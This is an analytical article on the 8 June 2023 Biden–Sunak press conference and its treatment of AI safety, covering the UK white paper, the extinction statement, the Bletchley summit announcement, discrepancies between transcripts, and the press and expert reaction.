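# The Biden–Sunak press conference of 8 June 2023 and what it said about AI safety

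## How AI came onto the agenda of the visit

On 8 June 2023, US President Joe Biden and British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak held a joint press conference in the East Room of the White House, during Sunak's first visit there as prime minister. Their governments had just announced the Atlantic Declaration, an economic partnership document that includes a passage on AI. A day earlier, Britain had said it would host the first global summit on AI safety. In these documents, "AI safety" means preventing serious harm from AI systems, whether people misuse them or lose control of them.

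AI was one of many subjects on the agenda for the visit. On 7 June, the White House press secretary told reporters that Biden and Sunak would discuss their economic partnership, the war in Ukraine, clean energy, economic security and Northern Ireland (Jean-Pierre, 2023, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*). AI came only under "critical and emerging technologies". It became a headline subject in large part because of events in the ten weeks before the visit.

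### The British white paper

On 29 March 2023 the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, presented Britain's domestic policy on AI to Parliament in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper, or statement of what a government means to do. It contains five principles for anyone building or using AI: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge an outcome and have a harm put right. Existing regulators would apply the principles, each in its own field, and at first the principles would have no legal force. Ministers expected to later require regulators to "have due regard" to them, but would not do so if the voluntary approach worked.

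They also ruled out a new AI regulator. The framework applied to uses of AI rather than the technology itself, on the grounds that a chatbot summarising a long article carries very different risks from the same chatbot giving medical advice. Donelan warned in the foreword that "rushing to legislate too early" would burden businesses, and presented the freedom to take this approach as a benefit of leaving the European Union.

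The white paper's approach is somewhat at odds with what Sunak took to Washington in June, by which time his government, which wanted no AI regulator at home, was suggesting a global one. The two positions can be reconciled, since the white paper mostly concerned ordinary uses of AI across the economy and the June proposals concerned the most capable models. Still, a summit on the risks of particular AI systems meant examining the technology itself, which was not the white paper's main focus.

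### Meetings with the companies, and the G7

Biden had spoken publicly about AI several times before Sunak arrived. On 4 April, in *Remarks in a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers* (Biden, 2023), he said that technology companies had a responsibility to make sure their products were safe before releasing them, citing social media as an example of what happens without safeguards. When a reporter asked whether AI was dangerous, he answered, "It remains to be seen. It could be."

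A month later, on 4 May, Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials met the heads of four companies at the White House: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. According to the White House (2023) readout, they discussed how open companies should be about their systems, how to test whether a system was safe, and how to protect systems from attackers. The risks the officials listed ranged from national security to privacy, jobs and civil rights. Biden stopped by and told the executives that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger", according to a video he posted, which Musto (2023) reported on in *Biden says artificial intelligence scientists worried about tech overtaking human thinking*.

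He then carried the subject to Hiroshima, where the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies, held its summit that month. On the way into it Sunak told reporters that countries should develop AI "safely and securely and with guardrails in place", in the account of Bloomberg Government's *Sunak Strikes Cautious Tone on AI in Call for G-7 Regulation* (2023). "Guardrails" became his usual word for limits and safeguards on AI, and he did not define it further. (Biden had used it too, in April.)

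The leaders concentrated on generative AI, which produces text, images or music on request; ChatGPT is the best-known example. They set up a working group, the Hiroshima AI process, to discuss it and report by the end of the year. Its subjects would range from copyright to disinformation, according to Gulf Today's *G7 calls for responsible use of generative artificial intelligence* (2023). They settled little else. The Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *G7 summit calls for international AI standards* described them as "failing to come to any significant conclusions", and Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called it only "a good start". The British government later described the G7 members as united in wanting a shared approach. They did share that aim, but they had also written in their joint statement that policies "may vary across G7 members".

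Sunak held his own meeting with company heads on 24 May, in Downing Street. The guests were the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so he saw two of the four companies that had been at the White House and the London-based AI laboratory of a third. The joint statement, which appears in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), records that they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". An existential threat, in this usage, is one to the survival of humanity. The wording leaves open who raised it and how long anyone spent on it, but the phrase was now in an official British document about a meeting that the prime minister had led. The executives agreed to work with the Foundation Model Taskforce, a new government body with an initial £100 million. (Foundation models are large general-purpose systems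 that developers adapt to many tasks.)

### The extinction statement

On 30 May, six days after the Downing Street meeting, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the one-sentence extinction statement. The signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The statement made news because of who signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists and both winners of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, also signed. So did Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the three company heads Sunak had just met, but leaders at Meta did not.

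The sentence in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* contains no probability, date or policy, more or less by design. The statement explains that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a succinct text might open up the discussion. Its brevity let people sign who may have agreed on little else, and let politicians cite the warning without endorsing a particular remedy. In the press release, the organisation's director, Dan Hendrycks, went further and called for institutions and for global action on the scale of the effort to prevent nuclear war.

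Two days later, on 1 June, Biden touched on the same fear in a speech to graduating cadets in Colorado. In *Commencement Address at the United States Air Force Academy*, Biden (2023) said that he had met eight leading AI scientists in the Oval Office (he first said twelve, then corrected himself). "Some are very worried that AI can actually overtake human thinking and planning," he said, and he called the technology "an incredible opportunity, but a lot to deal with". The short passage follows a remark about AI and 3D printing changing the character of war. Several days later Fox News reported that Biden had warned the cadets that AI could "overtake human thinking", but in the official transcript he attributes that worry to some of the scientists.

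### What Sunak wanted from Washington

The Times reported on 3 June that Downing Street was considering a global AI authority in London, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Most reporters called the proposed regulator a "watchdog". NDTV's *Rishi Sunak Considers Global AI Watchdog To Oversee Threats* relayed the story and explained that the IAEA monitors the use of nuclear energy, promotes safety standards and checks that countries do not divert the technology to military ends.

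Two other ideas accompanied it: a summit in Britain and a "CERN for AI", an international research body named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The Wilson Center's *Sunak Meets with Biden* presented the three as a single "grand plan" and predicted a warm reception for them.

These proposals did not all have the same standing. The summit became official policy on 7 June, and the press release announcing it refers to an "international framework" and a "shared approach" but does not mention a regulator. Until then, the public had heard about the watchdog largely through press reports, and Sunak himself spoke about the ambition on the record only after he returned to Britain. On 12 June, in the UK government's *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), he said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation as well as its intellectual home, which does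 not quite commit him to a new agency.

Sunak had a clear political reason to lead with AI. *Experts say AI could pose same risks as nuclear war and pandemics* (McGrath, 2023) noted that hopes of a full free trade agreement with the United States were gone for the time being. Sunak was making his first White House visit as prime minister and needed something to bring back. Michigan Public (2023) thought he "may have more luck" with Biden on AI than on his other business.

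### Outside the US–EU talks

Britain's difficulty was that the United States was already discussing AI with the European Union through the Trade and Technology Council, which the two had set up in June 2021. *Democratic digital governance needs UK and its allies* (Lawrence, 2022) described Britain as "noticeably absent" from the council while it took up subjects that Britain had championed elsewhere, including AI. Britain left the EU in January 2020, before the council existed, so the Wilson Center was not quite right to write that Britain had "lost its membership" through Brexit.

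The council met in Luleå, Sweden, on 31 May, eight days before the press conference. The White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2023) describes three expert groups working on AI terminology, standards and risk monitoring. The groups had produced a list of 65 key terms with shared definitions, and the two sides now planned a catalogue of existing and emerging risks. US and EU leaders also said there that they were drafting a voluntary code of conduct for AI companies, as a stopgap for the years it would take to pass laws, according to NY1's *U.S., EU working to develop voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023).

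The IET's *Voluntary AI ethics code could come within weeks, EU chief says* reported that Margrethe Vestager, the European Commission vice-president who co-chaired the meeting, thought the code could appear "within weeks" and hoped that Britain, Canada, Japan and India would join. Britain could therefore expect an invitation to sign a text that others had drafted, an uncomfortable position for a government that wanted to host a global AI regulator. Fox News also relayed a Politico report from March that the Biden administration had quietly turned down repeated British requests for closer talks on AI standards.

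British ministers argued that being outside the EU let them move faster, while critics of the bid thought that being outside had reduced Britain's influence. When an MP asked that November whether the government was seeking admission to the council, the minister Trevelyan (2023), in *Trade*, replied that it was not.

### The announcement of 7 June

Sunak was already in Washington when his office announced a summit on AI safety, late on Wednesday 7 June. According to the UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), countries, companies and researchers would meet in the autumn to "agree safety measures to evaluate and monitor the most significant risks from AI", including those from "frontier systems", or frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The government gave no exact date or venue, but the event became the AI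 Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November.

Officials referred to the extinction statement in the text, writing that dozens of experts had warned the previous week of dangers to humanity like those of pandemics or nuclear weapons. If Politico's sources were right, Sunak had already discussed the idea of a summit with the company heads on 24 May, before the statement was published. The statement therefore probably gave an existing plan its urgency and some of its language, rather than prompting the plan.

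The release quoted five executives, who offered different kinds of support. Hassabis said that the summit would play "a critical role" in bringing governments, companies and researchers together. Amodei commended the prime minister and added that an enormous amount of work on safety remained. Hugh Milward of Microsoft UK backed "multi-lateral agreement". Marc Warner, who ran Faculty, a British AI company working with OpenAI, praised Britain's ability to lead. Alex Karp of Palantir, an American data-analysis company that had just chosen Britain for its European AI headquarters, talked about London's software engineers and did not mention the summit or safety. The release mentioned OpenAI's new London office but quoted nobody from the company. It partly served to announce investments, and it also covered extra university scholarships.

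Bloomberg's *Sunak to Pitch Leading AI Role for UK* (2023) quoted a television interview that Monday in which Matt Clifford, who was advising Sunak on the new taskforce, said that AI could within two years help people make bioweapons or launch cyberattacks that would "kill many humans". Sunak gave interviews of his own on the Wednesday, and told Sky News: "I'm not going to get into the business of scaremongering people." He added that the technology's own creators had talked about "risks on a scale on parallel with nuclear war and pandemics", that people would rightly worry when they heard this, and that this was why he had brought the companies together.

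Up to that point Sunak was passing on other people's fears, much as Biden had done in Colorado. But according to McGrath's report, he then said that AI "poses risks, not just existential, but also risks as misuse of the technology". Here Sunak himself described the risk as existential, almost in passing, and did not say how likely he thought it was. He was cheerful elsewhere the same day. *Sunak says he would let robots look after his grandmother* (Mitchell and Devlin, 2023) reported that he would be comfortable with robots teaching his children.

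Reporters also pressed Sunak on whether a mid-sized country could achieve much between the United States and the EU. He replied, "That mid-size country happens to be a global leader in AI" (Hughes, 2023, *Sunak announces UK will host AI summit ahead of talks with Biden*). He told the BBC that no democracy except the United States matched Britain's strength in the field. The comparison excluded China; his government ranked Britain third in the world, behind the United States and China. Downing Street described the summit as a gathering of "like-minded countries", and a spokesman denied that it was an alliance against China and Russia.

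In Washington that afternoon, apparently before the summit announcement had gone out, a reporter asked Jean-Pierre whether Biden thought a global AI watchdog was needed and whether he would support one. Without answering yes or no, she said that AI should develop "in a responsible way", mentioned Harris's meeting with the four chief executives and the need to protect Americans' privacy, and declined to get ahead of the leaders' conversation. Minutes later she declined in almost the same words when another reporter asked whether Biden might discuss the next head of NATO with Sunak, who was promoting his defence secretary for the job. Her answer on the watchdog is therefore weak evidence of the White House's view of the idea.

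## What Biden and Sunak said about AI

The press conference began at 2:16 p.m., with smoke from Canadian wildfires hanging over Washington, and Biden spoke first about air quality. AI took up a modest part of what followed. By the timings in Factba.se's *Press Conference* (2023), a transcript that keeps the speakers' stumbles, the two leaders spent a little over six of nearly forty-two minutes on AI and the technologies they grouped with it. The official catalogue entry, from the Office of the Federal Register (2023), lists more than forty subjects, and AI shares one of them with "other emerging technologies". (Cancer research is another, though it came up only because Biden said AI might cure the disease.)

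### The opening statements

Biden reached AI about four and a half minutes in. According to the official text, in The American Presidency Project's *The President's News Conference With Prime Minister Rishi Sunak* (2023), he named it third, after semiconductors and quantum computing, among technologies that would shape the future. He said Britain and the United States were working together to develop them "safely and responsibly and jointly". He promised more joint research and stronger efforts to stop hostile countries from using British or American inventions for military or intelligence purposes. The danger he described here was the wrong governments obtaining the technology. He did not mention accidents, loss of control or the extinction statement before moving straight on to Ukraine.

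Sunak turned to AI after discussing Ukraine, £14 billion of American investment, an agreement on data transfers and negotiations on critical minerals. He too first listed it with quantum computing and semiconductors as a field for joint research, but he then discussed its safety separately. He said the pioneers of AI had warned the week before about "the scale of the challenge, as well as the opportunity". This was a mild paraphrase of the extinction statement, a single sentence that does not mention opportunity.

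Sunak called the two countries "the world's foremost democratic AI powers" and said that he and Biden had that day "agreed to work together on AI safety, including multilaterally". He added that Britain looked forward to hosting the first global summit on AI safety later that year.

Sunak announced three things on AI in his opening remarks: joint research, cooperation on safety and the summit. The summit had been public since the previous evening. The agreement to cooperate on safety was the new part, and he gave no date, budget or institution for it. Biden never used the phrase "AI safety" that afternoon.

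Sunak then said that some people had wondered what kind of partner Britain would be after Brexit. Part of his answer was that it now had the freedom to regulate technologies like AI "more quickly and flexibly". He gave no example. Judging by his government's March white paper, Britain was so far using that freedom mainly to hold off on new laws, which may well have been flexible but didn't show that it could regulate more quickly.

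### The one question about AI

The leaders called on four reporters. James Politi of the Financial Times asked about Ukraine, Chris Mason of the BBC about trade, and Chris Smyth of The Times about globalisation and the next head of NATO. Only Laura Barrón-López of PBS NewsHour asked about AI, and she put those questions to Sunak after asking Biden about state laws restricting the rights of transgender people.

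Her first question to Sunak was what Britain was doing with the United States to protect elections from AI-generated disinformation spread "at scale by foreign actors". She then brought up the warning by AI leaders and asked how regulating AI would be any different from the world's efforts so far on climate change, "another existential threat". She described the warning as being about what the technology could do to humanity "if misused". The extinction statement does not limit the risk to misuse, and several of its signatories also worried about systems that nobody had misused.

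Sunak did not answer the question about elections. His reply lasted under two minutes and did not include the words "election", "disinformation" or "foreign". He came closest when he mentioned "a series of measures that we can implement working cooperatively", but he did not name any of them.

Sunak was a little more forthcoming about regulation. He said that AI posed "very real risks" and that leaders had to put guardrails in place. He and Biden had discussed this in Hiroshima and were "aligned in wanting to discuss with other countries what those guardrails should be". This was an agreement to hold a discussion, and it left the content of the guardrails open. He also said that the White House had convened "all the companies" and that Downing Street had done the same, though only four companies attended the White House meeting and three the Downing Street one.

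In comparing AI with climate change, Barrón-López implicitly criticised decades of diplomacy for not solving the climate problem. Sunak treated that diplomacy as an example to follow. He said countries came together at COP, the annual UN climate conference, to cut emissions, raise money and share research, and should bring "that same spirit of urgency" to AI. The only contrast he drew, indirectly, was that AI was moving faster than people had anticipated. He did not say why governments that had struggled to agree on emissions would do better on AI, or whether the rules would be binding.

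### The venture capitalist's essay

Sunak had begun that reply with AI's benefits. He told Barrón-López that "one of your leading venture capitalists" had published an essay that "made the point very eloquently yesterday". He did not name the author, who was almost certainly Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the Silicon Valley investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

Identifying the essay as Andreessen's is an inference, and the dates are off by a day. Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*, reported that Andreessen published his manifesto of nearly 7,000 words on Tuesday 6 June. Sunak spoke on Thursday, so his "yesterday" would strictly be Wednesday. But Fortune was still covering the essay on Wednesday, when Shin (2023) wrote that Andreessen had "just published" it, and Sunak could easily have mistaken the day or seen the essay that Wednesday.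 The essay is otherwise a close fit, since it was a long piece on the benefits of AI, published that week by a prominent American venture capitalist.

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) predicted an endlessly patient tutor for every child, an AI collaborator for every scientist, faster economic growth and fewer deaths in war. He called developing AI "a moral obligation". This much agrees with what Sunak said about AI's benefits.

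The two men disagreed sharply about risk. Andreessen listed five fears: that AI would kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality, or help bad people do bad things. He dismissed the first four as "not actually real". He called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity "a profound category error" because software, unlike animals, had not evolved to fight for survival. He argued that AI was mathematics and code that people built, owned and controlled. It was not alive, and would no more come alive than a toaster would, so it had no goals.

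He also objected that the fear was unscientific, since those who held it offered no testable hypothesis and no way of knowing when danger was near, and he wrote that concern about AI risk had become a cult. He questioned motives too, dividing supporters of regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely believed in the danger, and "Bootleggers", company heads who would profit from rules that kept out competitors. The names come from the American prohibition of alcohol, which suited both preachers and smugglers.

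The argument that AI is not dangerous because it is not alive is weak. A chess program is not alive either, but it works reliably towards checkmate, and many researchers worry that far more capable systems could work just as reliably towards something their builders did not intend. Andreessen's demand for a testable hypothesis is a stronger objection, at least to a warning as brief as the extinction statement. The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay, saw no plausible scenario in which AI killed everyone, but complained that Andreessen had called names instead of answering the question. Jacobs also found Andreessen inconsistent for calling AI "infinitely compassionate" when praising it but treating it as mere code when playing down the danger.

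Andreessen also had money at stake. According to TIME, his firm backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023. He later said he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*).

Sunak recommended Andreessen's essay about fourteen minutes after citing the extinction statement as a reason to act, though Andreessen thought the fear behind that statement was superstition. Andreessen also regarded worry about AI and misinformation, the subject of Barrón-López's question, as a route to censorship, and told readers not to let "the thought police suppress AI". Sunak may have read only a summary, though, and he credited the essay with one point, that AI would bring great benefits, before beginning the case for guardrails in his next sentence.

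### Biden's answer to a question about trade

Biden gave the longest passage on AI in reply to a question about trade. Mason asked Sunak whether the Atlantic Declaration was an admission that he had failed to get a free trade deal, and asked Biden why he would not agree to one. Biden never gave a reason. He listed areas in which the two countries were cooperating, starting with critical minerals. The second was "cooperating on data and AI", which he discussed for nearly three minutes.

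Biden began by saying that AI had limitless possibilities but required great care, "not relative to one another but relative to the issue". He seems to have meant that the allies should be wary of the technology and not of each other. He said that when he convened industry leaders ("I think there were 13"), "the very architects" of AI were "very concerned about it getting out of hand". It is unclear which meeting he had in mind, because the number matches neither the May meeting at the White House nor the group of scientists he had mentioned in Colorado. As in Colorado, he was relaying other people's fears, but this time he concluded from them that "we've got to make sure we're all on the same page".

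He then gave his own view that AI had the potential to cure cancer and also "to do great damage if it's not controlled". He did not say what kind of damage he meant or who should control AI.

Biden then raised the most specific idea of the afternoon, warning that he would "overstate it": "We're looking for watermarks on everything" that AI produced, "so we know from whence it comes". A watermark here is a mark built into AI-generated text, images or sound so that people can detect their origin. Biden did not say whether companies would have to add them or by when, so this was a hope rather than an announcement. It was also the closest either leader came to addressing disinformation, though it came in an answer to a different reporter.

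Biden then turned to restrictions on American investment abroad and described a private conversation with China's president, Xi Jinping. Biden said Xi had asked why he was "not transferring certain technological capabilities", and he had replied that China was using them for "weapons of mass destruction and intelligence intervention". He had told Xi that they would have a very different relationship if they could "work out something on that". This is only Biden's account, and he did not date the conversation or identify the technology. Only the remarks before and after the story connect it to AI.

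Biden broke off and started again, saying he did not think there had ever been "as fundamental potential technological change" in human history as AI presented. He twice said, "It is staggering." He said some industry leaders were concerned about whether a machine would "begin to think for itself, not need to be programmed". "Not need to be programmed" is a loose description, since engineers already train such systems on data instead of writing out rules for them. Biden granted that it sounded like science fiction, then said that some of it was "close to science fiction", which could mean either that the fear was far-fetched or that the fiction was coming true. His next words were "It has enormous potential."

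Biden mentioned Britain's role twice in his answer. He first said the United States was looking to Britain "to lead that effort this fall", putting together a proposal and a group of nations, but the second time he said "help lead". He said there was no country he had greater faith in to "negotiate our way through this", and that the two governments were "in lockstep". This was much warmer than anything his press secretary had said the day before, and it gave Sunak the endorsement he had come for. The timing fits the planned summit, though Biden did not use the word "summit" or say what the proposal would contain.

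AI came up once more, by accident, when Biden told Smyth that the United States was building "an AI capacity" and corrected himself to "a semiconductor capacity". In his closing remarks, which were about aid to poorer countries, he called global warming the "single most consequential threat to humanity" if the world did not deal with it. He was not comparing it with AI, which he had described as the greatest technological change in history within the previous ten minutes or so. Nobody followed up, and as he left, reporters shouted questions about a bribery allegation and the Justice Department.

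### Where the versions differ

CNN published rush transcripts and warned that they might not be final. *Trump Aides Gather Ahead Of Potential Indictment* (2023), named after the bigger story on American television that day, covers the opening statements and mistranscribes AUKUS, the defence pact with Australia, as "aqueous". *Biden & British PM Hold Joint News Conference* (2023) covers the questions. The news agency AFP tidied Biden's sentences but still put them in quotation marks in its report, which the Manila Bulletin ran as *US, Britain forge pact to counter new threats* (2023).

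| Subject | Official text | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Sunak on what calls for urgency | "the challenges and opportunities that AI poses" | CNN: "the opportunities that A.I. poses" |
| Biden on the scale of change | "in the history of human endeavor" | CNN: "in the history of the U.N. endeavor" |
| Biden to Xi | "If we can work out something on that" | CNN: "we'd work out something on that" |
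| Biden on AI | "It is staggering. It is staggering." | AFP: "The potential of AI is staggering" |
| Biden on Britain | "no country closer to us than Great Britain" | AFP: "there's no country that comes close" |

Most of these are harmless, but two of CNN's errors affect the meaning. CNN leaves out "challenges", so Sunak sounds urgent only about AI's benefits. It also leaves out "if", so Biden appears to have told Xi that they would reach an arrangement, when he had only raised the possibility.

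Transcripts differ on what Sunak said the two leaders had agreed. After describing climate cooperation, he said that it was "part of our conversations and agreement today". The official text has a full stop there and starts a new sentence about the need for urgency on AI, so the agreement concerns climate and green technology. Factba.se has a colon and the word "that", which makes urgency on AI the thing agreed, and CNN's version reads much the same way. The official reading follows better from the sentence before it, but only the recording could settle what he said, and even that might not settle what he meant.

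The official text is sometimes worse than other transcripts. It quotes Biden as saying of AI, "It is in a limitless capacity", where both other transcripts have the more natural "It is a limitless capacity". Official versions can also disagree. In the Oval Office that morning, a reporter asked Biden about the wildfire smoke. The White House (2023) gives the question as "Any response — federal response to the smoke", while The American Presidency Project's *Remarks Prior to a Meeting With Prime Minister Rishi Sunak* (2023) begins it with "Anything we should know".

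News reports also mixed up the occasions and speakers of some remarks. AFP wrote that both leaders saw the biggest economic changes since the Industrial Revolution, driven partly by AI. That exchange took place in the Oval Office before the press conference. Biden named AI, telling Sunak that he wanted to hear his views on it, while Sunak spoke of "new technologies". An Associated Press report in Navy Times (2023) credited Biden with the line "We will put our values front and center", which the official text gives to Sunak. A Reuters report in The Daily Star, *Biden, Sunak pledge AI, minerals, Ukraine partnership*, said Sunak described a first-of-its-kind partnership "on artificial intelligence and other economic and commercial relations". Sunak did call the agreement the first of its kind, but he was talking about the whole economic package.

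AFP's report also mentioned Biden's support for the summit in the same sentence as Sunak's wish to host a global AI regulator, so a reader could easily conclude that Biden had backed both. Neither leader mentions a regulator in the transcript, so the press conference is not evidence that Biden supported or rejected one.

A good transcript can settle who said what and in which order, but it is much weaker evidence of policy. Sunak's statement that he and Biden had "agreed" to work on AI safety shows that he announced an agreement, with Biden standing beside him, but it doesn't show what the terms were. Biden's line about watermarks may have come from a plan his officials were already drafting, or he may have thought of it on the spot, and the transcript would read the same either way. The Atlantic Declaration is a better guide to what the governments had agreed, because officials on both sides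 had to settle its wording before the press conference.

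## How the press, politicians and experts reacted

Most commentary on AI that June concerned the summit plan or Sunak's visit as a whole, and much of it appeared before he and Biden took any questions. It shows what people expected and what they stood to gain or lose, but not what the visit achieved, which nobody knew yet.

### Coverage of the press conference

Barrón-López, the reporter who had asked about AI, criticised Sunak's answer in that evening's PBS NewsHour segment, by Nawaz, Barrón-López and Sagalyn. When the anchor, Amna Nawaz, asked what Sunak had said about regulating the technology, Barrón-López replied, "He dodged a little bit," and explained that he had not given specifics about how either country would do it. The transcript supports her criticism, though she did not tell viewers that he had also skipped her question about elections. She gave Biden some credit for raising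 watermarks, but an expert consulted by the programme doubted they would work. She also said Sunak appeared to want "a governing body around A.I.", which he had not mentioned at the press conference.

The big news agencies all put AI near the top of their reports, but they gave it different amounts of room. The Associated Press report, *Biden, Sunak vow to stick together on Ukraine* (Madhani and Kim, 2023), opened with Ukraine and named AI at the end of its first sentence. It returned to AI more than halfway through, after electric-car minerals, the NATO job and an anecdote about Churchill and Roosevelt. It did not mention the lack of a free trade deal. PBS first posted the story at 10:45 that morning and updated it in the afternoon, so the order of topics may partly reflect what the reporters expected to happen.

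The Reuters report, published by Inquirer News as *Biden and UK's Sunak pledge AI, minerals, Ukraine partnership* (2023), put AI first in its headline, which made AI look like the main business of the day. The article mentioned the lack of a trade deal in its third paragraph and covered the AI summit in one paragraph near the end, which said that the leaders' discussion had "touched on" AI safety.

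AFP reported, in the Manila Bulletin, that the leaders showed "a united front" on two matters, AI and Ukraine, and that Sunak "came away empty-handed" on trade. It also described warnings that "sentient machines could wipe out humanity". The extinction statement does not mention sentience, and a system would not need to be sentient to be dangerous.

The news agencies disagreed about what Biden had found "staggering". AFP reported that it was AI's potential, while Madhani and Kim of the AP reported that it was the challenges. Biden had specified neither, but AFP's wording makes him sound excited and the AP's makes him sound worried.

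At least one specialist newsletter in Washington gave the visit little coverage. In its 15 June issue, CSET (2023), a Georgetown University centre that studies security and emerging technology, mentioned the US–UK agreement once, in a parenthesis in an item about federal research strategy, and called it the "Atlantic Partnership".

Lawyers took more interest in the document, though mainly in its provisions on data transfers. The International Bar Association's *New UK–US pact puts data and AI regulation front and centre* quoted Adam Rose of the law firm Mishcon de Reya, who pointed out that the Atlantic Declaration avoids the term "AI regulation" and "is short on detail". The article's headline gives a different impression. Rose did credit the text with recognising that any approach to regulation had to be global. Chris Holder of the law firm Bristows was more hopeful, saying the declaration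 would help the AI industry worldwide if it began to draw the parties together.

### Whether Britain could lead

The argument about Britain's standing began before the leaders met. *In his 1st White House visit, Rishi Sunak talks Ukraine, AI*, an NPR report published by Michigan Public, quoted Mujtaba Rahman, who ran European analysis at the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy. He saw "something of a scramble" by Sunak to win an influential role in a quickly maturing debate, and thought it would be "very hard". NPR and AFP both pointed to Washington's existing work with the EU as an obstacle, and AFP wrote of "headwinds" for Sunak. Kim Darroch, a former British ambassador to Washington, argued in the NPR report that Britain could still "bring something to the table", but his examples were military aid to Ukraine and contributions to NATO.

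Some observers suspected that Britain's wish to lead had come before its interest in AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who worries about extinction from AI, wrote in *AI #15* (2023), an issue of his weekly newsletter written just before the press conference, that "the UK needs to show leadership in something, and AI it is." He quoted a report in which a government adviser said that officials had given Sunak a list of technologies where Britain might lead on international standards. Sunak chose AI over semiconductors and space. If the adviser was right, Sunak wanted Britain to lead in some technology before he settled on AI. That would help explain why so many people asked about Britain's motives, though his concern about AI could still be sincere. The Week's *Rishi Sunak's gambit*, a digest of press comment, reported the cynical view that he was seeking some global significance for the country after Brexit.

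In the interviews that Bloomberg reported, Sunak based his case for Britain on its number of AI companies, the money invested in them and the quality of its research. He also cited his May meeting with the three company heads as proof that he was already taking a "leadership role".

These are reasonable measures of how good a country is at AI, but the critics were mostly asking why anyone would follow its rules. *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance*, published by the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House in October 2023, explains the difference. Technology companies tend to adopt the EU's strict standards because they want access to its huge consumer market, a pattern known as the "Brussels effect". A "London effect" would at first have to rest on Britain's ability to bring people together and set an example. A strong research base helps with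 both, but it can't compel anyone to follow Britain's rules.

Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist whom The Week quoted at length, made a better case for Britain. She found it "hard not to cringe" at Sunak's talk of leading the way, but argued that he might succeed. She said Britain could write rules quickly outside the EU, whose own AI Act was two years from taking effect, and that lobbying by Silicon Valley made an independent American regulator unlikely any time soon. Britain also had strong commercial lawyers, and Google DeepMind's technologists regularly advised its government. Her point about speed is weak, because it assumes Britain meant to write rules, and the government had put off legislation in its March white paper.

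The Week also quoted the entrepreneur Brent Hoberman, who was delighted and called it a "pivotal" moment for British technology. *The Economist* was less enthusiastic. Its leader of 17 June, *How Britain can become an AI superpower* (2023), asked whether Britain could "realistically" lead. According to The Week's summary, the magazine welcomed Sunak's energy but thought American dominance would keep drawing away capital, people and ideas. Britain also lacked the clusters of specialised chips that large models need, and might struggle to supply them with affordable clean power. This objection concerns Britain's AI industry more than its role as a diplomatic host, but Sunak promoted the two together, which made them easy to confuse.

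Other critics objected to adding another forum rather than to Britain. Chatham House recalled complaints in June that the summit added to the many processes already under way. It agreed that the summit would need to coordinate with existing efforts, especially the Global Partnership on AI, an international forum that Britain had promised to build on in its announcement.

### Who would be invited

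The summit announcement of 7 June included no guest list. SiliconANGLE's *UK announces global summit to discuss safety measures for AI* (2023) called the first reaction "mixed" and cited a Politico report that the government would say only that it wanted "like-minded nations". Some took this to mean the summit's real purpose was an AI alliance against China and Russia.

The UK government release can be read as treating China either as too important to leave out of the summit or as the rival the allies were organising against. It says "likeminded" allies and companies would develop an international framework, but that the summit would gather "key countries". It also ranks China second in the world in AI, ahead of Britain.

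Some researchers wanted China at the summit. In July, Garfinkel and Heim wrote in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* that it was perhaps a "critical and fleeting opportunity" to bring China into global AI governance. They drew on a workshop at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. The case for including China is fairly strong if the danger comes from the most capable models, since much of that danger would remain if one of the two leading AI powers ignored the safety measures. By late October, Chatham House was describing a summit that would bring the United States and China together, although the hints in June had suggested otherwise.

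Others objected to the prominence of companies. Rachel Coldicutt, who runs Careful Industries, a London consultancy on technology and social justice, said the government's release included voices from DeepMind, Anthropic, Palantir, Microsoft and Faculty, but "not a single voice from civil society or academia" and nobody who had been harmed by an algorithm. Her criticism appeared in an Ars Technica article that also ran as Creative Collaboration's *UK's plans for "first global summit" on AI safety draw criticism* (2023).

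Her complaint was accurate about the release but less well supported about the summit, because the government had not said that these firms would attend or that others would not. Still, officials had promised to invite countries, companies and researchers, and had not mentioned civil society. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did mention it in his quotation in the same release.

The companies' responses were friendly, as one would expect from quotations that a government chose for its press release. They are better evidence of the companies' interests than of their opinions about safety. OpenAI and Anthropic had opened London offices the month before, and Palantir already employed more than 800 people in Britain. The release referred to AI endangering humanity, but Alex Karp of Palantir spoke in it about the survival of organisations, which he thought would depend on how well they adopted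 AI.

### Extinction or present harms

The Ars Technica article also reported a deeper objection from Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face. She labelled Palantir "military/defense" and DeepMind "X-risk/AGI" (existential risk and artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most tasks). She wrote sarcastically that a summit featuring such companies was "very promising for addressing the real and current risks of AI", such as its military use. Chatham House later summarised the sceptics' argument that those who warned about the most powerful models had not explained how the harm would happen and had drawn attention away from jobs and discrimination.

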